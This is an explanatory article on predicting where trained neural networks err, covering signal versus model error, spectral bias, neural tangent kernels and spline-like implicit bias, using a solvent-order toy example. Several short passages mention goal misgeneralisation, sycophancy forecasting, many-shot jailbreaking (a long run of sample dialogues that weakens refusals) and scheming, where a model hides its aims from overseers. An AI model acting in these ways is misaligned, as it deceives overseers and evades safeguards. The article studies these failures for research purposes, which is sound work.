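# Predicting where a trained model will depart from its intended target

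## What it means to predict where a model will go wrong

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers train it by running an algorithm that repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters until the outputs score well on a set of examples. The trained network almost never behaves as its developers wanted on every possible input, but its errors tend to cluster. Researchers have tried to predict these clusters from the data, the task and the training method, working out beforehand which inputs the network will get wrong and by how much.

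As a toy example, a supplier of industrial solvent wants a model to approve small orders and refuse large ones. The model takes the number of litres ordered and outputs a score from 1 (approve) to 0 (refuse). The score should fall smoothly from 1 to 0 between 40 and 60 litres. The one exception is orders from 69 to 71 litres, which the model should approve because the solvent also ships in sealed 70-litre drums that are safe to handle.

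The intended target, $f^*$, is that wish written out for every possible input. The training signal is what the developers can train on. For the supplier, it is past orders that clerks marked "approve" or "refuse"; for other systems, it may be demonstrations or numerical rewards. The learned function is the mapping from litres to score that the network computes after training. According to Analytics India Magazine, a DeepMind team made much the same distinction in 2018 between an ideal specification (the developers' wishes), a design specification (the objective they write down) and a revealed specification (what the system does).

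### Two ways for an error to get in

Write $s(x)$ for the mark the clerks would put on an order of $x$ litres if it reached them, and $\hat f(x)$ for the learned score. Then

$$\hat f(x) - f^*(x) = \underbrace{[s(x) - f^*(x)]}_{\text{signal error}} + \underbrace{[\hat f(x) - s(x)]}_{\text{model error}}$$

If nobody told the clerks about the drums, they refuse 70-litre orders, and a network that copies them perfectly makes the same mistake, which is pure signal error. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, treat this kind of gap between the true objective and the proxy used for learning as the alignment problem, and point out that it can persist even when learning is perfect. Their main example is a car trained to imitate human drivers. Many people roll slowly through stop signs, so a car that imitates them perfectly does too.

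Model error can also occur when the objective is correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a well-known case in which a game-playing agent was rewarded only for collecting a coin. In training, reaching the coin coincided with reaching the end of the level, and the agent learned to go to the end of the level. It learned the wrong goal even though the reward was correct. Alignment researchers call this goal misgeneralisation and call a faulty objective goal misspecification, and one system can have both.

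People draw the boundary between proxy error and model error in different places. A cow detector whose training pictures show cows only on grass may fail on a cow standing on sand. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua count the choice of data as part of the proxy, so they would attribute this failure to the proxy. Under the split above, it is a model error, because anyone labelling the sand picture would have written "cow".

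Statistical learning theory has a standard breakdown of model error, which Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, set beside misspecification. Approximation error arises when no setting of the parameters can reproduce the signal, estimation error when the training set is only a sample of the inputs that matter, and optimisation error when the algorithm stops short of the best fit. Maier and colleagues argue that all of them are above zero in practice, so that no trained model exactly meets its objective. (They also write each term as non-negative. That isn't quite right for optimisation error: a run that stops early can do better on new inputs than one that fits its sample perfectly.)

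These quantities are averages over all inputs, so they don't show where the errors occur. A supplier who knows only that the mean error is 0.02 can't tell whether every score is off by 0.02 or one order in fifty is completely wrong.

The two parts of the error can also cancel, depending on the learning method and the shape of the flaw in the signal. Suppose the clerks know all the rules, but one mistakenly approves a few scattered orders at 83 or 91 litres. A network biased towards smooth curves will tend not to fit those isolated mistakes, so it will match the target there instead of the signal. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) describes an experiment of this kind, in which some of the training labels were corrupted. Accuracy on clean test data first rose dramatically, which suggests that the network fitted the correct labels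 before the corrupted ones. The same bias doesn't correct the missing drum rule, because leaving out that exception makes the signal smoother than the target, and the network learns the mistake easily.

### Inductive bias on one simple curve

Such habits are called inductive bias. Tom Mitchell, quoted by Gordon and desJardins, defined bias in 1980 as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. Every learning method needs a bias because many generalizations can fit the same examples. The supplier, for instance, has a finite number of marked orders, and infinitely many curves run through them.

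AISafety.info illustrates the idea with one of the crudest possible learners, applied to a log of how energetic someone feels over a couple of days. The learner joins neighbouring data points with straight lines and extends the outermost lines forever. Its predictions are decent near the logged points, but far from them the line falls indefinitely, whereas a person's energy goes up and down. No amount of data will make this learner match a repeating pattern everywhere.

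With correct marks at 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 litres, the same learner handles the slide from approval to refusal well but misses the drums completely. Adding a correct mark at 70 removes the error there, but the line now climbs from 0 at 60 litres to 1 at 70 and drops back to 0 at 80, so an order of 68 litres scores 0.8 when it should score 0. Anyone who knows the learner, the target and the positions of the marks can work this out before drawing any lines.

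Frequency and curvature describe what makes some parts of the target hard. Frequency is how fast a function's output oscillates as its input changes. The long slide from 1 to 0 is mostly low-frequency, while the narrow drum exception needs high frequencies. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Rahaman, Baratin et al., 2018) describes low-frequency functions as ones that "vary globally without local fluctuations". Networks tend to fit these functions first, which is known as spectral bias. Curvature, measured by the second derivative, is how sharply the function bends at a given input. It is zero on the flat stretches, modest at either end of the slide, and very large at the edges of the drum exception. Midway between two marks a distance $h$ apart, the straight-line learner misses a gently bending target by about $h^2/8$ times the curvature.

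**"Frequency" here means how quickly a function's output changes as its input changes, not how often something appears in the data.** If drums made up half the supplier's sales, data near 70 litres would be plentiful (its density would be high), but the exception would be exactly as high-frequency as before. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, 2021) also distinguishes a classifier's frequency from image frequency. A photograph of a striped shirt has high image frequencies because brightness changes quickly across it, while the classifier's frequency is how quickly its output changes as the photograph changes.

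Neural networks have no rule as rigid as "draw straight lines". Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, speaks of soft inductive biases, which rank solutions without forbidding any. His running example is a polynomial $f(x) = \sum_j w_j x^j$ with many terms, fitted by minimising

$$\text{misfit to the data} + \sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1.$$

The penalty on each coefficient $w_j$ grows with its order $j$. If the data lie on a straight line, many wiggly polynomials also pass through every point, but the line has the lowest penalty because all its higher coefficients are zero. If the data wiggle, the fit will use the higher terms because they reduce the error by more than they add to the penalty.

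In Wilson's account of the line, the bias decides between equally good fits. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) draws on a theory of Bayesian model selection which predicts that the bias will sometimes favour a simpler, less accurate solution over an accurate but more complex one. The solvent model could therefore, in principle, leave out the drum rule even when given correct marks at 70 litres.

When several models fit the data equally well, the problem is underspecified. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data. They trained networks for image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records, and found that models differing only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed could behave quite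 differently under stress tests.

They contrast this with structural failure, where the data themselves reward the wrong rule. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on the ink surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. Every well-trained copy of that classifier should learn to rely on the ink, so someone who inspects the photographs could predict the fault in advance. When the outcome depends on the seed instead, the best available forecast is that copies will disagree in this region, perhaps with odds for each outcome.

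### What counts as an advance prediction

A location prediction is an error map, meaning a statement of how large the error will be at each input or kind of input. To count as an advance prediction, it must be written down before training and be specific enough that the results could prove it wrong. Researchers then test whether it adds anything to common sense by scoring it against simple baselines, such as "the error will be the same everywhere" or "the error will grow with distance from the data".

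"Where" can mean three things. The most specific is a single input, as in the prediction that the straight-line learner will be off by 0.8 at 68 litres.

A coarser prediction names the kind of task on which the model will fail. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, gave the language model Gopher ten sample dialogues in which it had to ask the user for the values of two unknowns and then evaluate an expression. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when there were none, it asked redundant questions such as "What's 6?". To predict this failure, a forecaster would have had to identify expressions without unknowns as the problem before anyone ran the test.

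The coarsest predictions are about what kind of misbehaviour a model will show. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ask whether further training of a given model on a given dataset will make it, say, more sycophantic. They measure such changes with multiple-choice questions. In one, a user proposes to put all their savings into high-risk investments, and only one of the four possible replies applauds the plan. Forecasts of this kind cover cases like emergent misalignment, in which training on data with a narrow flaw produces broadly bad behaviour, but they don't identify which conversations will go wrong.

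Advance predictions are rare at any level of detail. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, complain that researchers describe trained models in great detail but rarely say beforehand what they expect a model to do. The exception they cite is the scaling law, a formula that predicts a network's final loss from its size and the amount of computation used to train it. It works reasonably well, but the loss is again an average over the data, so it shows how large the error is overall and not where the model will go wrong.

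In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) make a related criticism, that researchers often explain each surprising phenomenon with a separate hypothesis that need not apply to anything else. They want theories broad enough to carry over to new settings, and they recommend borrowing preregistration from the natural sciences, which means publishing the hypothesis and planned analysis before running the experiment.

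### Scoring a forecast

Where the prediction is a number at each input, researchers can compare predicted and measured errors directly. Where the question is yes or no, two scores are common. Imagine that the supplier's model now reads whole order forms, and that someone forecasts its chance of failing on four kinds of order:

| Kind of order | Forecast chance of failure | Did it fail? |
|---|---|---|
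| Drums | 0.9 | Yes |
| New customers | 0.6 | No |
| Handwritten forms | 0.4 | Yes |
| Under 10 litres | 0.1 | No |

AUROC is the chance that the forecaster ranks a case that happened above one that did not. There are four such pairs here. Drums rank above both kinds that went well, and handwritten forms rank above small orders but below new customers. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

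The Brier score is the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome, counting a failure as 1 and a success as 0. Here it is $(0.1^2 + 0.6^2 + 0.6^2 + 0.1^2)/4 = 0.185$. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 gets 0.25.

AUROC and the Brier score measure different things. Halving every forecast in the table doesn't change the ranking, so the AUROC stays at 0.75, but the Brier score worsens to about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 0.5 every time.

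Plain accuracy is a poor guide when failures are uncommon. In the test set that Chen and colleagues built, the misbehaviour occurred in only about 22% of cases, so a forecaster who always says "no" is right about 78% of the time without identifying any failures. A Brier score of 0.25 is also too easy a target, because someone who knew only the 22% figure and always gave it as their forecast would get a better score of about 0.17.

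### Stories told afterwards

*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, applies this standard to explanations of out-of-distribution failure, meaning failure on inputs unlike the training data. Two of its examples are the reversal curse (a model trained on "A is B" often cannot supply "B is A") and many-shot jailbreaking, in which a long run of sample dialogues in the prompt makes a model less likely to refuse. The agenda criticizes most current explanations of such failures as "post-hoc stories". A typical one is that the model "latched onto a brittle shortcut". No quantitative theory could have predicted the failure.

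The complaint is fair. We could say the solvent model had learned a shortcut whether it approved everything near 70 litres or refused every drum, so the supplier could not have used that explanation to predict which would happen.

The UK AI Security Institute also says that a better account would have to come from understanding inductive bias, because training data fix a model's behaviour on only a narrow slice of inputs and inductive bias decides the rest. The question is whether anyone understands these biases well enough to map a model's errors in advance, and how much such a map would cover. The prospects look good for a one-dimensional curve. Developers of large language models, however, mostly want to know which unwanted behaviour will appear, and it is far from obvious that facts about frequency and curvature help predict this. A commenter on *Understanding and Controlling LLM Generalization*,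 a post about steering what language models learn, wrote that research on inductive bias seemed to concern "a much lower level of abstraction" than scheming, where a model hides its aims from its overseers. Forecasters could also extrapolate from how earlier models turned out, without a theory of inductive bias. Biderman and colleagues accept that this can work but object that such a predictor may explain nothing.

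## Why networks learn low frequencies first

Spectral bias is probably the best-understood inductive bias of neural networks. On simple problems, researchers can derive it from the training rule and calculate how much longer a network will take to fit one frequency than another. Rahaman and colleagues described the effect in 2018, and Zhi-Qin John Xu's group independently reported it the same year, calling it the frequency principle. Much of the derivation came from 2019 work on very wide networks.

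The basic reason is that when a training step corrects the output at one input, it also shifts the output at neighbouring inputs. These corrections add up when the output is too high at all of the inputs, and partly cancel when it is too high at one and too low at the next. Slowly varying errors therefore shrink faster than rapidly oscillating ones.

### From a training step to a kernel

To make this exact, write $f(x;\theta)$ for the network's output at input $x$ when its parameters are $\theta$. Training starts from random parameters $\theta_0$. While the parameters stay close to that start, the output is roughly linear in them:

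$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta f$ is a list with one entry per parameter, giving how much the output at $x$ moves when that parameter moves. (The network is still a curved function of $x$. Only its dependence on the parameters has become linear.)

Let the loss be half the sum of squared errors, and let $r(x_j) = f(x_j;\theta) - s(x_j)$ be the error at training input $x_j$, measured against the training signal $s$. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the parameters by

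$$\Delta\theta = -\eta \sum_j r(x_j)\,\nabla_\theta f(x_j;\theta_0).$$

Substituting this into the linear approximation gives the change in output at any input $x$, including inputs outside the training set:

$$\Delta f(x) = -\eta \sum_j K(x,x_j)\, r(x_j), \qquad K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0).$$

$K$ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output at another. For the straight-line model $f(x) = ax + b$, the gradient with respect to $(a, b)$ is $(x, 1)$, so $K(x,x') = xx' + 1$. Suppose the output is 1 too high at $x' = 2$ and the learning rate is 0.1. One training step on that input lowers the output by 0.5 there and by 0.7 at $x = 3$, and leaves it unchanged at $x = -0.5$.

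In a real network the gradients depend on the parameters, so $K$ changes during training. The theory becomes tractable in the limit of very wide networks, where $K$ is an average over very many random units and each parameter moves only slightly to fit the data. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille, 2026) gives a recent account of this limit. At infinite width, with suitable scaling of the weights, $K$ stays constant throughout training. At finite width, the corrections depend on the ratio of the network's depth to its width.

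With $K$ constant, every training step multiplies the list of errors at the training inputs by the same matrix:

$$r_{t+1} = (I - \eta K)\, r_t$$

For example, suppose there are two training inputs, and $K$ is 2 between each input and itself and 1 between the two. If both errors are $+1$, multiplying by $K$ turns $(1, 1)$ into $(3, 3)$. If the errors are $+1$ and $-1$, it leaves $(1, -1)$ unchanged. Equal errors therefore shrink three times as fast as opposite ones, and neither pattern turns into the other.

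Patterns that $K$ only rescales are its eigenvectors, or eigenfunctions when the inputs form a continuum, and the scaling factors (3 and 1 here) are the eigenvalues. Any set of errors is a sum of such patterns. If $a_i(t)$ is the amount of pattern $i$ left after $t$ steps, and $\lambda_i$ is its eigenvalue, then

$$a_i(t) = (1-\eta\lambda_i)^t\, a_i(0) \approx e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}\, a_i(0).$$

Each part of the error shrinks exponentially, with an exponent equal to learning rate times eigenvalue times training time.

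This argument relies on infinite width, which no real network has. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, proved a version for two-layer networks of finite width. Given enough data and units, the error in the leading eigenfunctions after $T$ steps is at most $2(1-\lambda)^T$ times its original size, plus a small remainder, where $\lambda$ is the smallest of their eigenvalues. The required width grows as $\lambda$ shrinks, so the bound is guaranteed for a fairly narrow network only on the simplest components of the signal.

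### Frequencies on a circle

The role of frequency depends on the shape of the eigenfunctions, which in turn depends on the network and the data. *Training Dynamics of Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Kalvankar, 2026) analyses the simplest case, where inputs are spread evenly around a circle, for a network with one hidden layer. The random starting weights favour no direction, so $K$ depends only on the angle between two inputs. Applying $K$ to a pattern of errors therefore blurs it by the same amount everywhere. A blurred sine wave is still a sine wave of the same frequency, but with a smaller amplitude. Sines and cosines are therefore the eigenfunctions, and each eigenvalue is the factor by which the blur scales the wave. The blur largely preserves long waves but almost erases short ones.

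*The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* gives these factors for a two-layer network of ReLU units, which output $\max(0, z)$ for a weighted sum $z$ of their inputs. Its authors trained only the first layer in this analysis. The kernel at angle $\varphi$ (between 0 and $\pi$) is then

$$\kappa(\varphi) = \frac{(1+\cos\varphi)(\pi-\varphi)}{4\pi}.$$

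For frequencies $k \ge 2$, the eigenvalues are proportional to $1/k^2$ when $k$ is odd and to $(k^2+1)/(k^2-1)^2$ when $k$ is even, which quickly approaches $1/k^2$ as $k$ grows. They fall off at this rate because $\kappa$ has a sharp corner at $\varphi = 0$, and the wave components of a corner fall off as $1/k^2$.

If training runs until the exponent for frequency 1 is 46, the error at that frequency falls to $e^{-46}$, or about $10^{-20}$, of its original size. If the eigenvalues fell as exactly $1/k^2$, the exponent for frequency 10 would be 0.46, and about 63% of the error at that frequency would remain. The actual difference is larger because the eigenvalue for frequency 1 is about twice what the $1/k^2$ pattern implies.

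| Frequency | Error left under an exact 1/k² law | Error left with the actual eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | practically none | practically none |
| 2 | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| 5 | 16% | 44% |
| 10 | 63% | 81% |
| 20 | 89% | 95% |

The same sum gives a rough map of the network's errors for the solvent supplier. We treat the range from 0 to 100 litres as a loop with correct marks densely spread around it, and set the target to 0 everywhere except for the drum orders from 69 to 71 litres. A bump that narrow is a sum of waves with frequencies up to several dozen. Under the exact $1/k^2$ law, at the moment shown in the table, the learned bump is too low and too wide: the score for a 70-litre order has reached only about 0.4, and a 67-litre order, which should score 0, gets about 0.14.

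### Checking the predicted times

The 2019 paper on convergence rates also tested the law by training networks on one wave at a time and counting the epochs (passes through the data) until the error fell to 5% of its starting value. For a two-layer network, the count grew as $k^{1.94}$. The exponent was also 1.94 for a network with five hidden layers, and it was 2.11 for a ten-layer residual network, whose layers add to their input instead of replacing it. A classification task gave 2.34. The paper fitted one overall constant per curve, so the experiments tested how training time grows with frequency, not how long training takes. Very low frequencies took slightly longer than predicted.

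One illustration in the paper fits the law much less well. A network trained on the sum of two waves, with frequencies 4 and 14, matched the slower wave after 50 epochs and the whole function only after about 22,000. The ratio is 440, compared with about 12 under the $k^2$ law and 14.6 from the exact eigenvalues. The paper doesn't explain the gap. It also doesn't state a common threshold for "fitted", and a difference in thresholds could account for some of the gap, but hardly all of it. Even if the slower wave counted as fitted with half its error left, the faster one would have had to train until about a billionth of its error remained to produce this ratio. More likely, this network departed from the constant-kernel dynamics. The single-wave experiments are much better evidence for the law because they used the same 5% threshold throughout.

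The theory also predicted from the architecture that two-layer networks without bias terms would fail on some targets that look easy. A bias term (no relation to inductive bias) is a constant that each unit normally adds to its weighted sum, and earlier theoretical work had left these terms out to simplify the mathematics. Without them, the eigenvalues for frequencies 3, 5, 7 and all higher odd numbers are zero, and a two-layer network cannot represent those waves. When the researchers trained such a network on 51 points from a wave of frequency 3, it passed through every point but went badly wrong between them.

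High frequencies take even longer to learn when inputs have more dimensions. On the surface of an ordinary sphere, the predicted time to learn frequency $k$ grows roughly as $k^3$, and measured exponents ranged from 2.74 to 3.13. Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020) showed in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* that the time grows roughly as $k^d$ for $d$-dimensional inputs, and that on uneven data it also depends on how much data lies near each point.

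The $k^d$ scaling applies when the frequency is large compared with the number of dimensions, so it doesn't rule out learning low frequencies on images with thousands of pixels. Cao and colleagues proved a bound that is more useful at low frequencies. With $d = 100$ and $k = 3$, it guarantees an eigenvalue of at least about $10^{-4}$, while the older bound guaranteed only about $10^{-48}$ (both up to constant factors).

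### Sine waves, shaken weights and flowers

Rahaman and colleagues worked with networks further from the idealised limit, with six layers of 256 ReLU units, and trained them with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. The target was a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50, sampled at 200 evenly spaced points. Over 80,000 training steps they repeatedly measured how much of each wave the network had reproduced, averaging the results over ten runs. The networks learned the lower frequencies first, even when the frequency-50 wave was ten times as tall as the frequency-5 wave, so that missing it added a hundred times as much squared error.

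Rahaman and colleagues next shifted all the parameters of trained networks by a small amount in a random direction. The high-frequency waves faded much sooner than the low ones. They infer that a network needs finely tuned parameters to express high frequencies, and that such settings fill only a small volume of the parameter space. If so, random changes to the weights after training should damage narrow exceptions before they damage the broad rule. Further training doesn't change the weights at random, so this is only suggestive for fine-tuned models.

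Their explanation for the learning order differs from the kernel account. They proved that the high-frequency content of a ReLU network depends on how steep its function can be, which depends on the size of its weights. Gradient descent increases the weights only gradually, so the network learns high frequencies later. In their experiments, the weights did grow as the network learned the higher frequencies. In the constant-kernel limit, the weights hardly change, yet the network still learns low frequencies first. The two mechanisms can operate together in an ordinary network, and the experiments don't distinguish between them.

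An experiment on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, tested whether the bias holds beyond one dimension. It used two kinds of digit, labelled 0 and 1, and added the wave $\beta\sin(k\lVert x\rVert)$ to the labels, where $\lVert x\rVert$ is the length of the image's list of pixel values. The networks were then tested against clean labels. Low-frequency noise substantially raised the error, because the networks learned it along with the digits. With high-frequency noise, the error fell early in training and rose later, and making the noise stronger barely changed the lowest error reached. In a follow-up that used the eigenfunctions of a standard kernel instead of sine waves, the network matched the true labels at around step 200 and learned the noise only after that.

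The last finding poses the most difficulty for predicting errors. Rahaman and colleagues placed their data on a closed curve in the plane, shaped like a flower with $L$ petals, and trained the network to learn waves along the curve with frequencies from 20 to 200. The high frequencies were easier to learn when the flower had more petals. A point travelling once around a 20-petal flower moves away from the centre and back 20 times, so its distance from the centre is a wave of frequency 20 along the curve. This wave is simple for the network because the network's only input is position in the plane, and distance from the centre varies gently across the plane.

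Frequency therefore depends on how developers present the inputs. A rule that looks jagged in the variable a person has in mind may be smooth in the variables the network receives. The drum exception is a narrow spike as a function of litres, but if the order form also had a field for container type, approving sealed drums would become an easy, low-frequency rule.

Two networks that differed only in their random starting weights classified the points on a 20-petal flower-shaped curve almost perfectly but disagreed over much of the rest of the plane. Both had learned low-frequency functions. Because many such functions fit the training data, the preference for low frequencies was not enough to predict what either network would do away from the curve.

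### Image classifiers

Researchers can't directly analyze the frequencies in an image classifier, because they can't sample a function of thousands of pixels densely enough. Fridovich-Keil devised two indirect measures and applied them to modern networks for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes).

The first measure extends the label-noise experiment to ten classes. For each CIFAR-10 training image, it spreads some of the correct class's probability evenly over all ten classes, with the amount varying as a wave in $\lVert x\rVert$. The score is the network's loss on clean test labels minus its loss on test labels with the same wave added, so a higher score means the network has learned more of the wave. Networks fitted waves of low enough frequency almost immediately, but did not fit the highest-frequency waves within 250 epochs.

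This supports spectral bias in realistic classifiers, but $\lVert x\rVert$ is roughly the overall brightness of an image, so the wave tests only one way images can differ. When Fridovich-Keil used waves along other directions, networks learned them most easily along directions that correspond to coarse image patterns, which dominate natural photographs. The experiment doesn't show whether the cause is data density, the small magnitude of fine patterns in photographs or the convolutional architecture.

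For the second measure, Fridovich-Keil blended one test image gradually into another, ran the classifier on the 50 to 100 blends, and calculated what share of the variation in its output was above a cutoff frequency. This needs no change to the training labels, so it also works on finished models. As CIFAR-10 models trained, their output became more high-frequency on paths between images of different classes but *less* high-frequency on paths between images of the same class, which the simple account of spectral bias doesn't predict.

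Across six architectures, more accurate models showed a wider gap between the two kinds of path. The gap also widened with longer training, more data, better data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) and self-distillation, in which a second copy of the network learns from the outputs of the first. Mixup, an augmentation method that blends pairs of training images, widened the gap at mild settings but narrowed it at strong ones.

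On ImageNet, the gap between the two kinds of path also grew during training, but the within-class frequency fell for some architectures and rose for others. ResNet50, a standard image network, had higher within-class frequencies on classes whose pictures vary a lot.

A single ordering from low to high frequency is too coarse for an error map, because a good classifier ends up smooth over most of the input space and sharp where the class changes. Fridovich-Keil measured the shape of the learned function rather than its errors, and an equal blend of two photographs is an unusual input, so the results don't directly show where such classifiers fail.

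### What sets the strength of the bias

The $1/k^2$ law comes from a particular kernel, and a different architecture has a different kernel. In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues isolated the effect of architecture by studying untrained networks with random weights. They evaluated each network on a grid of inputs and measured the complexity of the resulting function by its average frequency, by the order of the polynomials needed to describe it, and by how well it compressed. The three measures agreed closely.

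Random ReLU networks almost always computed simple functions, whatever their depth or weight size. Networks with other activation functions (the curve each unit applies to its weighted sum), such as tanh, Gaussian or sine, became much more complex with greater depth or larger weights. Residual connections reduced complexity. Layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network to a standard range, removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying internal signals together, as the attention layers of language models do, increased complexity. Untrained copies of the language model GPT-2 also tended to produce simple, compressible sequences, and changing their activation function affected this tendency in much the same way.

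Teney and colleagues conclude that an architecture is biased towards a particular level of complexity, which need not be low. The bias also appeared in trained networks. They tested networks on three versions of a modular-arithmetic task, in which the correct answer alternates as a sum of integers grows, slowly in one version and rapidly in another. ReLU networks could reach perfect accuracy on the training data in the rapid versions but failed on new examples. Some networks with other activation functions, tuned towards higher complexity, solved all three versions.

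In another experiment, both a handwritten digit and a strip of colour beside it predicted the label. Networks biased towards simple functions relied on the colour. Networks tuned to an intermediate complexity read the digit most accurately, and accuracy fell at higher complexity. The activation function therefore partly determined which of the two rules a network learned. High complexity alone did not guarantee success, and some activation functions failed on the arithmetic however the researchers tuned them.

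Width may affect how far training can move a network from its initial preference for low frequencies without changing that preference. Teney and colleagues found that width made no difference to the complexity of random networks, which are untrained, while Fridovich-Keil found that wider image classifiers fitted high-frequency noise more readily during training. This explanation would agree with the guarantee by Cao and colleagues that wider networks learn more of the harder components.

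If the kernel stays fixed at its initial value, finite width causes only a small error, which shrinks as one over the square root of the width. Kalvankar suggests that when the kernel can change during training, small networks reach a lower loss by strengthening its lowest-frequency components, which would reinforce the bias toward low frequencies. There is no formal theory of this case yet, and pretrained models complicate it further because earlier training has already shaped their kernels.

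Whether a preference for simple functions helps depends on the task. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used an algorithm to design an activation function for each dataset. The algorithm could produce almost any curve by adjusting about 50 points, and it kept the curves that gave the best accuracy on held-out data. For image classification, it found either curves close to the smooth ReLU variants already in wide use or wavelet-like curves that did no better. When the model had to output the digit in an image as a number instead of choosing among ten classes, with the same images and correct answers, the learned functions were clearly better than ReLU and the resulting models were more complex.

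On 16 datasets of tabular records, ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, and learned activation functions closed the gap. Teney and colleagues attribute this to targets that depend abruptly on single fields, such as the day of the week. Some datasets did not need learned activations, and on some the best models were the simple ones. A forecaster who knows only that a model uses ReLU units can guess that it will smooth over abrupt changes in the target, but needs to know the target to say whether there are any.

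Design can greatly change the bias in small models. *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures* (Dolean, 2026) multiplies each ReLU unit by a hat-shaped weight, so that the unit acts only within a small window of the input range. A training step that changes the model's output in one region then affects other regions much less. On one-dimensional curve fitting, the ratio of the fastest to the slowest rate of learning fell from 190,000 to 4.5, with models of the same size. The analysis covers models in which only the last layer learns, but the improvement persisted when the hidden layer was trained too.

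The result depended on the loss. Dolean also tried a loss common in physics problems, which penalises errors in the function's slope instead of its height. A wave's slope grows with its frequency, so this loss gives more weight to high-frequency errors. With the gated design, the spread in learning rates remained large, but the network learned low frequencies last instead of first.

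## How curvature, data density and initialisation place the error

A frequency describes a pattern across the whole input range, so knowing which frequencies a network has learned isn't enough to tell which orders the solvent supplier's model will get wrong. The learner that joins neighbouring marks with straight lines is a good place to start, because its error at each input can be calculated directly from the target and the marks.

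### Straight lines and cubic splines

Suppose two neighbouring marks are correct and lie a distance $h$ apart. At a distance $u$ from the left-hand mark, the line misses the target by $u(h-u)/2$ times the target's second derivative somewhere in the gap. The product $u(h-u)$ peaks halfway across, at $h^2/4$, so

$$|\hat f(x)-f^*(x)| \le \frac{h^2}{8}\,\max|f^{*\prime\prime}|.$$

With a spacing of 0.1, the error is at most 0.00125 when the second derivative is 1 and at most 0.125 when it is 100. Doubling the density of data points halves the spacing and cuts the bound to a quarter. The simplest error map is therefore curvature divided by the square of the data density.

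The bound assumes that the target has a second derivative, which doesn't exist at a jump. If the correct score jumps from 0 to 1 somewhere between two marks, the line climbs gradually across the gap and is wrong by at least 0.5 on one side of the jump. Extra marks narrow the region where the line is wrong but don't reduce the worst error.

Other learners have other maps. A cubic spline runs a separate cubic curve through each gap and joins the pieces so that the slope and second derivative match at every mark. For evenly spaced marks, and away from the ends of the data, its error is at most $5h^4/384$ times the largest *fourth* derivative of the target. At a spacing of 0.1, the two bounds compare as follows:

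| Target | Second derivative | Fourth derivative | Largest straight-line error | Largest cubic-spline error, away from the ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x^2/2$ | 1 | 0 | 0.00125 | practically none |
| $50x^2$ | 100 | 0 | 0.125 | practically none |
| $\sin 10x$ | up to 100 | up to 10,000 | 0.125 | 0.013 |

Straight-line interpolation fails where curvature is high, whereas a cubic spline fails where the curvature changes quickly. The curve $50x^2$ bends sharply everywhere, but a cubic spline has no trouble with it because its second derivative is constant. (The usual "natural" spline does go wrong near the ends, by about 0.05 in the outermost gap and 0.01 in the next, because it sets the second derivative to zero at both ends.) "The model fails where curvature is high" still works as shorthand for sine waves because all their derivatives grow with frequency.

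### Where a wide network bends cheaply

*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (Jin and Montúfar, 2020) proves that a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units also learns a kind of cubic spline if it is trained by gradient descent with small steps until it fits every training point.

The reason is that such a network can bend only at the kinks of its hidden units. Each unit outputs $\max(0, Wx+b)$, which is flat on one side of $x=-b/W$ and slopes on the other, and the network's output is a weighted sum of these shapes. When the network is very wide, $W$ and $b$ barely change during training, so the kinks stay where the random initialisation put them. Nearly all the learning happens in the output weights, which multiply the units. Among all the output weights that fit the marks, gradient descent finds those with the smallest sum of squared changes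 from their starting values.

Suppose the network has to bend by an amount $B$ near some input, and $N$ units have kinks there. If each supplies $B/N$, the sum of squared changes is $N(B/N)^2 = B^2/N$. Bending is cheap where kinks are plentiful. In the limit of infinite width, the learned function is the $g$ that minimises

$$\int \frac{1}{\zeta(x)}\,\bigl(g''(x)-f''(x;\theta_0)\bigr)^2\,dx \quad\text{subject to}\quad g(x_j)=s(x_j)\ \text{at every mark.}$$

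Here $\zeta(x)$ is the density of kinks at $x$ multiplied by the average of $W^2$ for the units that have them, since a steeper unit bends the output more for the same change in its output weight. Jin and Montúfar call $1/\zeta$ the curvature penalty. With $n$ hidden units, the trained network differs from $g$ by an amount of order $1/\sqrt n$, and the gap shrank at that rate in their experiments. (Strictly, the theorem applies after subtracting a straight line from the marks. It holds approximately without that adjustment.)

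The term $f''(x;\theta_0)$ is the second derivative of the untrained network. The penalty applies only to departures from it, so random wiggles in the starting function can remain after training wherever no training point corrects them.

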